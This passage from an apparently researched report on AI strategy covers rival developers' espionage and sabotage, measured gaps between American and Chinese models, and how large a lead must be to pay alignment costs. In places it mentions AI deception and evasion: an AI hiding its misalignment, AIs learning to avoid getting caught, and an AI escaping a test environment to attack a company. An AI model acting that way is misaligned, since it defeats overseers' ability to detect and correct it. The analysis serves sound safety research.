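People disagree about how much a rival would gain by spying on the leader or stealing its code. Bostrom thought that a rival which watched the leader closely might still need months to change its approach, and by then a fast takeoff could be over. A commenter in Grace's reading group asked why the rival could not simply run the leader's code as soon as it obtained it. Somebody replied that the code might not suit the rival's computers, and that the rival might take a while to accept that its own technology would not catch up. These delays would matter in a takeoff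 lasting weeks but hardly at all in one lasting years. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

Published research helps rivals even without theft. Bostrom later argued that openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities could intensify competition around the time that developers build advanced AI. That would reduce the alignment tax a developer could bear. He was more favourable to openness about safety methods and developers' goals. A leader that publishes its alignment methods but not its capabilities techniques could help its rivals to be careful while giving away less of its lead.

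Staff also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Kokotajlo believed that AI progress depends heavily on a few exceptional people talking face to face. If so, a company has fewer people to keep quiet, but it loses more each time one of them leaves. Automation could reduce this problem because an AI workforce, as Bostrom noted, has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe. But it would make theft more damaging, since whoever stole the model would get the research staff as well.

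### Sabotage by rivals

A state that fears being overtaken may try to damage the leading project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would respond this way to any state that tried to dominate the world through AI. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers from attacking each other. A rival could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. If every state expects this response, none has much reason to try to dominate the world through AI.

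Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had already argued that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons to expect a war. A government that races because it thinks superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage should assume that its rivals think so too, and that they will fight to survive. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma, because each state would prefer to hold back if it were confident the others would.

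Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney concluded in 2025 that the threat of mutual sabotage probably would not work, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the proposal needed changes before it could meet the conditions for deterrence. Knowing when to act is also difficult. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to stop it.

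Attacks on data centres could also lead to nuclear war, because the two leading countries in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war with the other over research that looked harmless. They think one would be more likely to take the risk if the other's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

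Sabotage could erase a project's lead without destroying the project. An attack that set the leader back four months would cut a six-month lead to two, whether the leader was careful or reckless. A rival would have many chances to attack during a five-year takeoff, but in a three-month takeoff it might not notice until the leader had finished. Deterrence is therefore least reliable in a fast takeoff, when a lead of a few months matters most.

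### Dominating everyone or carrying out one act

Complete world domination is a very high standard. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for 49 months and did not conquer the world. In Grace's reading group, one participant thought it could have done so by attacking Soviet cities before the Soviet Union could recover. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. Nobody can settle this question, but it is at least doubtful that a four-year monopoly on the most powerful weapon yet made gave the United States a decisive advantage.

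Acting alone would be harder now that several countries can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told Luisa Rodriguez in a podcast interview that nobody can test a first strike against the real target. AI might make such a strike more effective, but an attacker would want to be almost certain of success. A strike that destroyed 95% of a 400-warhead arsenal would leave 20 warheads. Winter-Levy and Lalwani thought the most plausible method was a cyberattack on the networks that connect leaders to their weapons, since some command bunkers are 700 metres underground.

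A country has less reason to race whatever the risk if its nuclear deterrent would still work after it lost, because coming second would then leave it with much more than nothing. Some models of AI races instead assume that the winner's advantage is total. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) sets the value of coming second at about zero, because the winner would dominate the loser militarily, politically and economically.

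A project that only wants to prevent a catastrophe may need much less power. Kokotajlo thought that a group with an aligned AI might decline to take over the world and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AGI projects. A participant in Grace's reading group imagined an AI that would intervene in human affairs only when something threatened everyone's existence. It could deal with a dangerous project by interfering with the project's hardware, without attacking any people. This might be fairly easy if the project belonged to a private company without government protection, but if a nuclear-armed state was protecting the project, the leader would face much the same deterrent as a would-be conqueror.

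The leader also has fewer rivals to worry about if it only wants to prevent a catastrophe. In that case only its usable lead matters, and careful competitors might even help. To dominate the world, it must be far ahead of everyone, because careful competitors would resist conquest too.

A limited act may also be possible sooner. Suppose the leader could carry one out four months into takeoff but would need ten months to be able to dominate everyone. With a six-month lead, it could complete the limited act two months before its rival's takeoff began. If it waited until it could dominate everyone, the rival would be four months into its own takeoff and could carry out a limited act of its own, perhaps against the leader.

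## How far apart AI developers are

At the end of 2026, the best Chinese AI models are about six or seven months behind the best American ones, and the leading American companies keep overtaking one another. The estimate of the gap is rough because nobody can measure a lead directly.

Nobody knows how long a rival will need to catch up with the leader until it has done so. Researchers instead measure how long ago the leader had the capability that the rival has now. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls the first the forward-looking gap and the second the backward-looking gap. They are equal if both developers improve at the same steady rate. But if the leader has just made a large jump, a rival might match what the leader had three months ago and still need a year to match what the leader has now.

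A leading developer deciding how much alignment work it can do while staying ahead would also want to know how many developers are close behind, how much less capable their systems are, and how much computing power they have. It would want to know about its rivals' unreleased models too, but outsiders cannot test those.

### The companies at the top

The research organization Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI has estimated that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Another of its estimates is 15 points a year since April 2024, and about 8 a year before that.

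Epoch AI also calculated how long each model stayed at the top of the index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the top place between February 2024 and June 2026, and their median time there was about seven weeks.

A model can spend seven weeks at the top without its developer being seven weeks ahead. Two companies with equally advanced research would keep swapping first place if they took turns releasing a model every seven weeks. Epoch also counts a change of leader however small the difference in score, and it tracks models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and then lost its place to OpenAI's o1, which led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months without a break.

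The scores give a better idea of how far apart the developers are. These are the best scores of six developers in mid-2026, with each difference converted into time at a rate of 14 to 15 points a year.

| Developer | Best score | Points behind OpenAI | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.3 | – | – |
| Anthropic | 161.0 | 0.3 | about a week |
| Google | 155.1 | 6.2 | about 5 months |
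| Meta | 154.6 | 6.7 | 5 to 6 months |
| Alibaba | 153.2 | 8.1 | 6 to 7 months |
| Z.ai | 152.7 | 8.6 | about 7 months |

Each score is uncertain by several points, so the order could easily be different. The number of close rivals also depends on the cutoff. Counting OpenAI, two companies were within one point of the top score, four within seven, and at least six within nine. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese developers, with different ones standing out at different times. A leader that has to worry about the least careful developer may have more to fear from those dozens of developers than from the one competitor whose score is about the same as its own.

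### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download these *open-weight* models, run them and remove their safeguards, and the developer cannot take back copies that have been downloaded.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that, from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. They compared models using an index calculated from benchmark results. For each day, they took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and treated the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations.

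This test is generous because an open model can pass it while probably still being worse. When Edwards and Emberson required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

At 14 to 15 points a year, four months of progress is about five points. But the average difference they measured was eight points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), which is more than six months of progress. The stricter test therefore agrees much better with the difference in capability. Eight points is also roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

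Even six months may be too low an estimate of the lag. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. The lag also varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a spatial reasoning test that uses photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture, on which open models were about seven months behind.

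### Why one ranking is not enough

The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and several people measured how far behind it was. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several hard benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By the time GLM-5.2 was released, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, so GLM-5.2 was far behind in capability even though it lagged by only a few months.

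*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyber capabilities. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and also ran longer tests in simulated networks. One of the longer tests is a 32-step attack on a company's network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, but only as well as the older Claude Opus 4.5 on the 32-step attack.

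| Test | American model for comparison | How far behind GLM-5.2 was |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Gemini 3 Pro, the first to score higher | 7 months |

DeepSeek's V4-Pro showed a similar pattern. It matched a model five months older on the short tasks, but on the long attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best at cyber tasks. AISI treats the long tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and because a model may get stuck through poor planning rather than lack of cyber skill. But poor planning still matters for judging danger, because an AI that loses its way after a few steps is much less able to carry out a large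 attack.

A broad ranking can hide this kind of difference. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index than Claude Opus 4.8, released only seven weeks earlier. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

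AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested K3 on cyberattacks and reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it was significantly worse than the newest American models. The Decoder noted that K3 was still better than GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. K3 might therefore nearly match American models as a commercial product but be well behind them in a capability that could make a system dangerous.

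The same problem can affect comparisons between American companies. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on Epoch's index, 166. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* records that it led on mathematics but not on software engineering. If software engineering matters most for automating AI research, the company with the highest overall score may not have the most important lead.

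Percentages are even harder to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between American and Chinese models at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. Yet in late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) cited scores of 65 and 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, the second 28% lower than the first.

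These numbers come from different tests, and a percentage gap depends on how the test keeps score. On Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one, the leading American model had 1,503 points in March 2026 and the leading Chinese model had 1,464. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports this as a gap of 2.7%. If Arena had started every model with an extra thousand points, the same gap would be 1.6%. Either way, people would be expected to prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons. These figures don't show how many months it would take to catch up.

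### China, the United States and computing power

Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Epoch found that Chinese models were an average of seven months behind over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. More recent estimates are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months, and Ahmed, citing Epoch, puts it at six to seven.

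The difference in computing power is much larger. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites the same figure from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, but as the ratio between the two countries' leading AI companies, including computing power that the Chinese companies rent abroad. Because these are different quantities, the figure is best taken as a rough indication.

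Spending is less lopsided. Heffernan reports a Goldman Sachs projection that five large American companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, against about $102 billion for four large Chinese ones, a ratio of about seven and a half to one. But Chinese companies get less for their money if they have to use Chinese chips. Epoch AI points out that the fastest links between Nvidia's chips carry more than twice as much data as Huawei's newest equivalent, and slow links leave chips waiting for data during training.

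The Institute for Progress estimated from past trends that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months. The actual gap is about half that. The institute attributes the difference to *distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. In September 2026, it said Alibaba had collected 151 million exchanges with its models in one campaign.

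There is little direct evidence of how much distillation helps, and the institute relied partly on DeepSeek's published experiments. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese researchers have made innovations of their own. Rivals also learn from gossip, departing staff and published research. Epoch AI adds that knowing something is possible may persuade a rival to work on it.

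A follower also benefits because the computing power needed to reach any given level of capability falls quickly. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that it halves every two months. At that rate, a rival with one-sixteenth of the leader's computing power could match today's best model in eight months. The estimate depends heavily on which models reached each level first. If the first model to reach a level used far more computing power than it needed, the estimate will overstate how fast progress was.

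### Models that companies keep to themselves

These measurements cover only models that outsiders can test. ChinaTalk reports that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models for internal use for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's author therefore adds two months to the American lead, which would make it about nine months. This is a personal estimate, though probably nobody outside the companies could make a much better one.

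The error could be larger for a single company. If two companies released equally good models on the same day, public tests would show a tie, even if one company had been using a much better model privately for four months. OpenAI and Anthropic were 0.3 points apart in mid-2026, but either could have been well ahead in private, and neither could be sure how far ahead the other was. This uncertainty can affect how much risk they take.

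If the leading company delays a release, public tests may also show its capability long after the company reached it. If the company used a model internally for four months before release and spent those months on alignment, part of its lead would be gone before public tests could measure it.

### Whether the gaps are closing

AISI has some of the best evidence on how far apart AI developers are. The open-weight models it tested from the first nine months of 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, and the two it tested in 2026 were 4 to 7 months behind. But the comparison does not cover Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 made some of the biggest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI does not claim to know when open models will match them.

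Epoch AI's figures, by contrast, suggest the gap has widened slightly. Its estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 put open models three months and about seven points behind, compared with four months and eight points in early 2026. These changes are small relative to the uncertainty in the scores. Taken together, the public measurements are better evidence of a fairly steady gap than of either country pulling away or China having caught up.

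The gap could still widen. Ahmed suggests that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as the United States tightens export controls and American companies restrict distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early estimate that its measures have cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99%. But Anthropic expects people to find ways around them, and a rival can still copy the code a model writes and the actions it takes.

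If American companies held their best models back for longer, rivals would have less to copy. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models at all. The full gap, which includes unreleased models, might then grow while the gap between released models stayed the same, since public tests would not include the leaders' newest models.

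Automated AI research could also widen the gap, but developers behind the leaders are trying it too. The Chinese company MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training, according to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank. CNAS worries that distillation is passing American gains to Chinese developers just as AI systems are becoming useful for research. No one has publicly measured how much automation has sped up either side's research.

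Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped distillation and the evasion of export controls. The lower end seems plausible because it is close to what the Institute for Progress calculated from computing power alone. But Anthropic competes with the companies these measures would hold back, and a 24-month lead would be far longer than any gap Epoch has recorded since 2023.

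## How much alignment cost a lead can pay for

A lead can offset an alignment cost only if more time would solve the problem. For example, a developer that needs four months to test its system can use a lead to do the testing. But if a system is safe only because it is too weak to stop anyone, its developer will still have that problem years later.

### Delays, running costs and ceilings

A *delay* is extra time before the leader can use its system at all. The developers may need to test the system, find out why it behaved strangely, or train it again, but this delay happens only once. A *running cost* slows the system down for as long as it is in use. If the system waits an hour while people check each hour of its work, every job takes twice as long, which is a running cost of 100%. A *ceiling* is a limit on what the system can safely do. For example, its developers might keep it away from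 some field of knowledge, or stop it from improving itself beyond the point where they understand it.

Leike's three taxes, described earlier, divide the costs differently. His time-to-deployment tax is a delay, but his performance tax could be either a running cost or a ceiling. Suppose two aligned systems both score 20% below their unaligned equivalents on an engineering test. One can solve every problem but runs out of time, so it would catch up if it had longer. The other cannot solve the hardest fifth of the problems however long it has.

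Spending money or computing power on alignment reduces a developer's lead only if it delays the developer. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026, Kokotajlo pointed out that a developer may have to train for longer to do the extra computation. If alignment adds 50% more computation to a four-month run, the run takes six months on the same chips, but perhaps still four if the developer can add 50% more chips. More chips do not speed up everything, such as the reading a person does to check the system's work.

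A ceiling on an AI's capabilities does no harm if the leader's plan doesn't require exceeding it. The AI in Arbital's emulation example could not model human minds, but it only had to design a brain scanner. If a leader with the same AI wanted to persuade every government to adopt a ban, it could not carry out that plan, however long its lead. It could look for a less demanding plan, or do more research until it could safely raise the ceiling. The research would cause a delay of unknown length, and it might fail.

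Slowness can also limit what an AI can achieve, however long it runs, when someone is working against it. If an AI needs ten hours to exploit a flaw in a rival's software, and the rival's AI finds and repairs such flaws in five, the first AI will not break in even with extra months.

A single project may well face all of these burdens, as did the one Yudkowsky imagined in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote in November 2017. He expected an unavoidable period of at least a year in which the developers had an AGI but could not yet align it well enough for even a minimal pivotal act. Once they could use it, they would still have to supervise it with great effort. They would also have to keep it far below superintelligence, because they would often have given up capability to keep its workings understandable.

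Yudkowsky thought an AGI under such a ceiling could not defend anyone against an unrestricted superintelligence, so its operators would have to monitor other projects very closely to make sure that nobody built one. He thought it would be simpler and safer to run any further superhuman research on the original AGI than to let others run their own. After that, the supervision would still be demanding, but it would no longer use up a lead, because no rival would be free to catch up.

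### Leading a single rival

The calculation below is an illustration created for this report, and its numbers are invented. All times are in months, measured from when the leader first has a dangerous-level system.

Let L be the leader's lead over the first incautious rival and m the safety margin, so that the usable lead is L − m. Alignment work delays the leader by D. The pivotal act would take E without any running tax, and a running tax of t stretches it to (1 + t)E. The leader succeeds in time if

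D + (1 + t)E ≤ L − m

Suppose the margin is two months, the delay is three, and the act would take two with no running tax. A nine-month lead gives the leader seven usable months. The delay leaves four months for a two-month act, so the leader can tolerate a running tax t of 100%. A seven-month lead gives it five usable months, which is just enough for the delay and the untaxed act, so t must be zero. With a six-month lead, it is a month short even if t is zero.

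The largest running tax the leader can bear is therefore (L − m − D)/E − 1. Each extra month of lead allows another 50 percentage points of running tax if the act takes two months, but only about 17 if it takes six. A leader that finds a quicker way to stop its rivals can therefore use a less efficient system. If the act took four months instead of two, the leader would use up the whole nine-month lead even with no running tax.

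The leader can sometimes accept more of one alignment cost to reduce another. Suppose it could spend an extra month building software that checks the system's work, and this would cut the running tax from 100% to 25%. The delay would rise from three months to four, but the act would take two and a half months instead of four, so the leader would finish half a month sooner. If the act took only a week at full speed, the lower tax would save less than a week, and the leader would finish later.

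The lead required quickly becomes unrealistic as the running tax grows. Yudkowsky respected Christiano's plan for aligning AI but thought it was orders of magnitude too inefficient. If an aligned system took ten times as long as an unaligned one, the two-month act would take 20 months and the leader would need a lead of 25 months. If it took a hundred times as long, the leader would need a lead of about 17 years.

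Small mistakes matter as well. A leader with nine months might plan on a three-month delay and a running tax of 100%, which would use up all of its lead except its margin. If the delay turned out to be five months, the leader would have no room for any running tax without cutting into that margin. Large software projects often overrun by more than that.

### How long the delay might be

Yudkowsky's February 2017 estimate of an extra 50% or two years, whichever is less, gives a rough minimum for D. The two-year limit applies if the reckless project would take more than four years. The table uses the same two-month margin and two-month act as before, with no running tax.

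| Time the reckless project needs | Extra time the careful project needs | Lead required in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 10 months |
| 2 years | 12 months | 16 months |
| 4 years or more | 24 months | 28 months |

These leads are for a leader that does all the extra work after it reaches the dangerous level. If it can do some of the work earlier without slowing down, it needs a smaller lead. On the other hand, most people would want much better odds than the 25% that Yudkowsky's careful project had to exceed, and achieving them would presumably take longer.

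In *Six Dimensions*, Yudkowsky wrote that a project needs a lead of more than a year over less cautious projects. He called a project's resources "adequate" only if the project was two years ahead of everyone and competitors had no obvious way to catch up, even if they tried. In 2017 he considered DeepMind the obvious candidate. He thought it would be better still if much of the research community joined one project and thought it unwise to compete with it.

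Yudkowsky could imagine a developer taking ten or more extra years only if there were a single global project with orders of magnitude more computing power and researchers than anyone else, and something prevented others from starting their own. Such a project could choose the more understandable design whenever this conflicted with capability. He called this case unrealistic and advised people not to try to create it, because he expected they would only end up with another dangerous competitor.

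A 12-month delay in the example would require a 16-month lead, because the leader also needs two months for the act and two for the margin. With a two-year lead, the leader would have ten months for the two-month act and could tolerate a running tax of 400%. This fits Yudkowsky's view that one year is a bare minimum and two years is adequate. But he did not explain the one-year figure, except to call it part of the scenario he thought most likely. He published the document in May 2022 but wrote it before anyone built the large language models that now dominate the field.

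Kokotajlo also thinks alignment will probably take more than a year. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked why developers could not fix each problem within a month or two, as OpenAI might after its AI broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. He answered that a capable, misaligned AI might hide its misalignment until it no longer had to. Developers may therefore not see the worst failures until it is too late, even if they can quickly fix the ones they have seen.

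He also expected developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes to restart training with a different design. Four stops of three months each would add up to a year's delay. He was not sure that even a decade would be enough. He thought human researchers working alone would probably need longer than that, but a billion aligned AI researchers thinking 100 times faster than people might plausibly finish in a few years. However, the developer would first have to align those AI researchers, and a lead of only a few months may not be long enough to do that.

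### What Greenblatt's plans allow

Greenblatt's plans of October 2025 describe what a developer could do given the time available. In the last two, the goal is a handover, in which the developer lets AI systems take over most of the work of making later systems safe.

| Plan | Who provides the time | Time for safety work | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and keep takeoff slow and controlled |
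| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Concentrate on safety while the lead lasts |
| C | The leading company | 2 to 9 months | Work towards a fast and possibly rough handover |
| D | Almost nobody | No set amount | A small team uses limited computing power to get safety research out of AIs and prepare a plausibly safe handover |

Greenblatt also described a Plan E, in which hardly anyone at the company is working on the problem and the most useful thing to do is build political support.

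Unlike a pivotal act, a handover does not stop rivals by itself. It also takes time, and the leader would want to complete it before an incautious rival has a dangerous system. If the handover takes two months and the leader keeps two more as a margin, Plan C leaves at most five months for alignment delays. At the low end of Plan C's range, the margin alone uses up the whole lead. Plan B leaves eight to 32 months. A leader could therefore absorb the one-year delay that Yudkowsky expected under most of Plan B's range, but never under Plan C.

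Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. According to thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he was the second most accurate of 413 entrants at forecasting AI developments in 2025. Those forecasts could be checked soon afterwards, unlike a forecast of AI takeover. The plans also differ in how many people are trying to reduce the risk, so the gap between 7% and 75% does not measure the effect of extra time alone.

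Even so, Greenblatt recommended putting most effort into Plans C and D, where the developers have the least time. This makes sense if Plans A and B are unlikely. An alignment method that takes two years would be valuable under Plan B, but under Plan C the developers wouldn't have time to finish it.

### More than one incautious rival

The analysis so far assumes that the leader has one incautious rival and knows when that rival will finish. With several rivals and uncertain timing, the leader can only calculate its chance of finishing first. The next calculation is also an original illustration.

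Suppose n incautious rivals each reach the dangerous level at a random time after the leader, with a mean delay of 24 months. The delays are exponentially distributed, so a rival that has not yet arrived always has the same chance of arriving in the next month. The chance that a given rival has not arrived after five months is exp(−5/24), or 81%. If the rivals are independent, the chance that none has arrived by then is exp(−5n/24).

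Without a running tax, the leader needs a five-month lead to cover the three-month delay and the two-month act. A running tax of 100% doubles the length of the act, which raises the required lead to seven months. The leader no longer needs a separate margin, because the calculation already includes the uncertainty about when rivals will arrive.

| Incautious rivals | Average wait for the first | Chance that none arrives within 5 months | Chance that none arrives within 7 months |
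|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 81% | 75% |
| 2 | 12 months | 66% | 56% |
| 4 | 6 months | 43% | 31% |
| 8 | 3 months | 19% | 10% |

With eight rivals, each is still two years behind on average, but the leader can expect the first to catch up in three months. For at least an even chance of finishing before any rival catches up, the leader could take more than eight months against two rivals but only about two months against eight. Against two rivals, it could therefore tolerate a running tax of about 166%. Against eight, it would run out of time before it finished its alignment work, so even a perfectly efficient system would not help unless the leader could also shorten the delay from that work.

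To have a 90% chance, the leader would have to finish within about five and a half weeks against two rivals, or ten days against eight.

The exponential distribution understates the leader's chance of staying ahead over short periods when rivals are well behind, because it allows a rival to arrive the day after the leader does. If every rival needed at least three months, followed by the same random wait, the chance that none arrived within five months would rise to 85% for two rivals and 51% for eight. A dependable lead of a few months over every rival would help more than a long average lead that some rivals might close much sooner.

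### When rivals copy

Developers are not independent if they copy the leader or each other. If they steal the same files, read the same papers, or train on the same model's answers, several could reach the dangerous level at about the same time.

In an extreme case, all eight rivals are waiting for the same leak and can do nothing without it. They will arrive together or not at all, so the leader in effect faces one rival. If the average wait for the leak were 24 months, the leader would have an 81% chance of getting its five months, instead of the 19% it has against eight independent rivals. But copying is usually faster than doing the research. If the average wait were only six months, the chance would be 43%, which is still better than against eight independent rivals but worse than against two.

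Copying may therefore help or hurt the leader's chance of finishing first, depending on how much it speeds rivals up. It also makes coming second worse. A leader that was a month late might still manage to deal with one rival that had just built a dangerous system, but if the others had copied that system within the month, the leader would face eight such rivals.

Yudkowsky was particularly worried about leaks. He guessed that if a careful project's key ideas leaked, somebody could use them to build an unaligned AGI with a tenth of the labour and in less time. He thought that if several governments or spy agencies obtained the code, at least one would probably misjudge the danger, and each would fear the others.

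He therefore wanted a project to limit secrets to the staff who needed them and to run its AGI on computers with no outside connection, in a guarded room. These precautions would add to the alignment tax, but they would be worth it if they took less time than the project would otherwise expect to lose to a leak. If a project had a one in three chance of losing six months of lead to theft, and could prevent this with one month of security work, it would gain a month on average.

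Rivals that depend on copying the leader can also slow down when the leader does, which is why Kokotajlo expected a slowdown in the United States to slow China too. If a rival nine months behind could work only half as fast without anything new to copy, it would need 18 months to catch up. A leader would be unwise to count on this, since the rival might already have copied much of what it needed.

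### Leaders that do not know their lead or will not spend it

One practical objection to this arithmetic is that no leader knows L, because public tests are only a rough guide to it. The delay is just as hard to predict, especially if an AI might hide its faults.

Uncertainty about the length of a lead makes an efficient alignment method more valuable. Suppose a leader thinks its lead is equally likely to be six, nine or 12 months, and that it needs three months for alignment work and two for the act. If its aligned system has no running tax, it will finish in five months, in time in every case. A running tax of 100% would double the length of the act, so the leader would need seven months and have a one in three chance of finishing too late. If it knew that its lead was nine months, the average of the three, it could safely accept the slower system.

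The other objection is more damaging, because it applies even to a company that knows it is far ahead. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky imagines an argument between two people at a leading AI company. One wants to wait until they can show that the next system is safe. The other replies that a less cautious company would just go ahead. The second person also rejects lobbying the government to regulate everyone, because other countries would catch up, and stronger security, because it would take too long. Finally, the first asks for a larger share of the budget for speculative safety research, but the second says the company needs that money to stay ahead.

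The story illustrates how a manager can use the same reason to reject almost any cost, including security measures that would protect the lead, but it isn't evidence of how companies behave. The manager also believes the danger is nearly over, because the company has trained its AIs to stop causing incidents and known incidents have fallen. The colleague suspects that the AIs have only become better at not getting caught, but cannot prove it.

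If a company's managers will use only part of its usable lead, only that part counts. In the earlier example, a nine-month lead gave the company seven usable months. If its managers allow only four months for the alignment work and the act together, the company is no better off than one with a six-month lead, and it cannot finish in time whatever the running tax.

Cheaper alignment methods would help even a company with a long lead, because its managers would be more likely to use them. Karnofsky thought the cautious employee would have a much easier argument to make if alignment research had produced fairly cheap additions to the training process and a few extra tests. The employee could then ask for those instead of asking the company to stop until an experimental line of research succeeded.

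A government could require the leading company to spend more of its lead on alignment, but it might also limit how much. In Plan C of *AI 2040*, a 2026 AI Futures Project scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, the United States regulates its AI companies only as much as it can without letting China win. (The scenario's lettered plans do not exactly match Greenblatt's.) Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Plan C would slow development by no more than a few months, less than the year or more he thinks alignment needs.

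In AI 2040's Plan D, the companies race as fast as they can. thezvi judged in 2026 that the world was mostly still following this plan. A company racing this way will use only alignment methods that delay it very little, even if it is many months ahead of its rivals.

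## What alignment must achieve when rivals are level

When no developer is far enough ahead to stop the others, aligned AI systems have to compete with unaligned ones for as long as both exist. In 2019 the computer engineer Wei Dai compared several "success stories", his term for ways in which safety research might lead to a good future. He had noticed that researchers who wanted "safe and efficient" AI sometimes meant different things by it.

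He described five. A *sovereign singleton* is an AI that takes over the world and runs it according to human values. A *pivotal tool* carries out one pivotal act and then waits for instructions. A *corrigible contender* lets people correct it, follows the wishes of a person or group, and competes for them against other AIs, some of which may be unaligned. An *interim quality-of-life improver* is a fairly safe, limited AI that does useful things such as curing diseases while governments hold back anything more dangerous. A *research assistant* helps a project that is already ahead to extend its lead.

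| Success story | Capability advantage it needs over competing AIs | Tolerates a loss of capability for safety | Assumes strong global coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign singleton | High | Yes | No |
| Pivotal tool | High | Yes | No |
| Corrigible contender | None | No | No |
| Interim quality-of-life improver | None | Yes | Yes |
| Research assistant | Low | Some | No |

In Wei Dai's table, a developer with neither a lead nor a global agreement has to build an aligned system as capable as any unaligned one. He calls this system a corrigible contender and rated it a harder safety problem than a pivotal tool. A pivotal tool can be slow or limited because its owner is well ahead of everyone else. A quality-of-life improver can also be less capable than unaligned systems, even if its owner has no lead, but only because governments keep dangerous competitors away.

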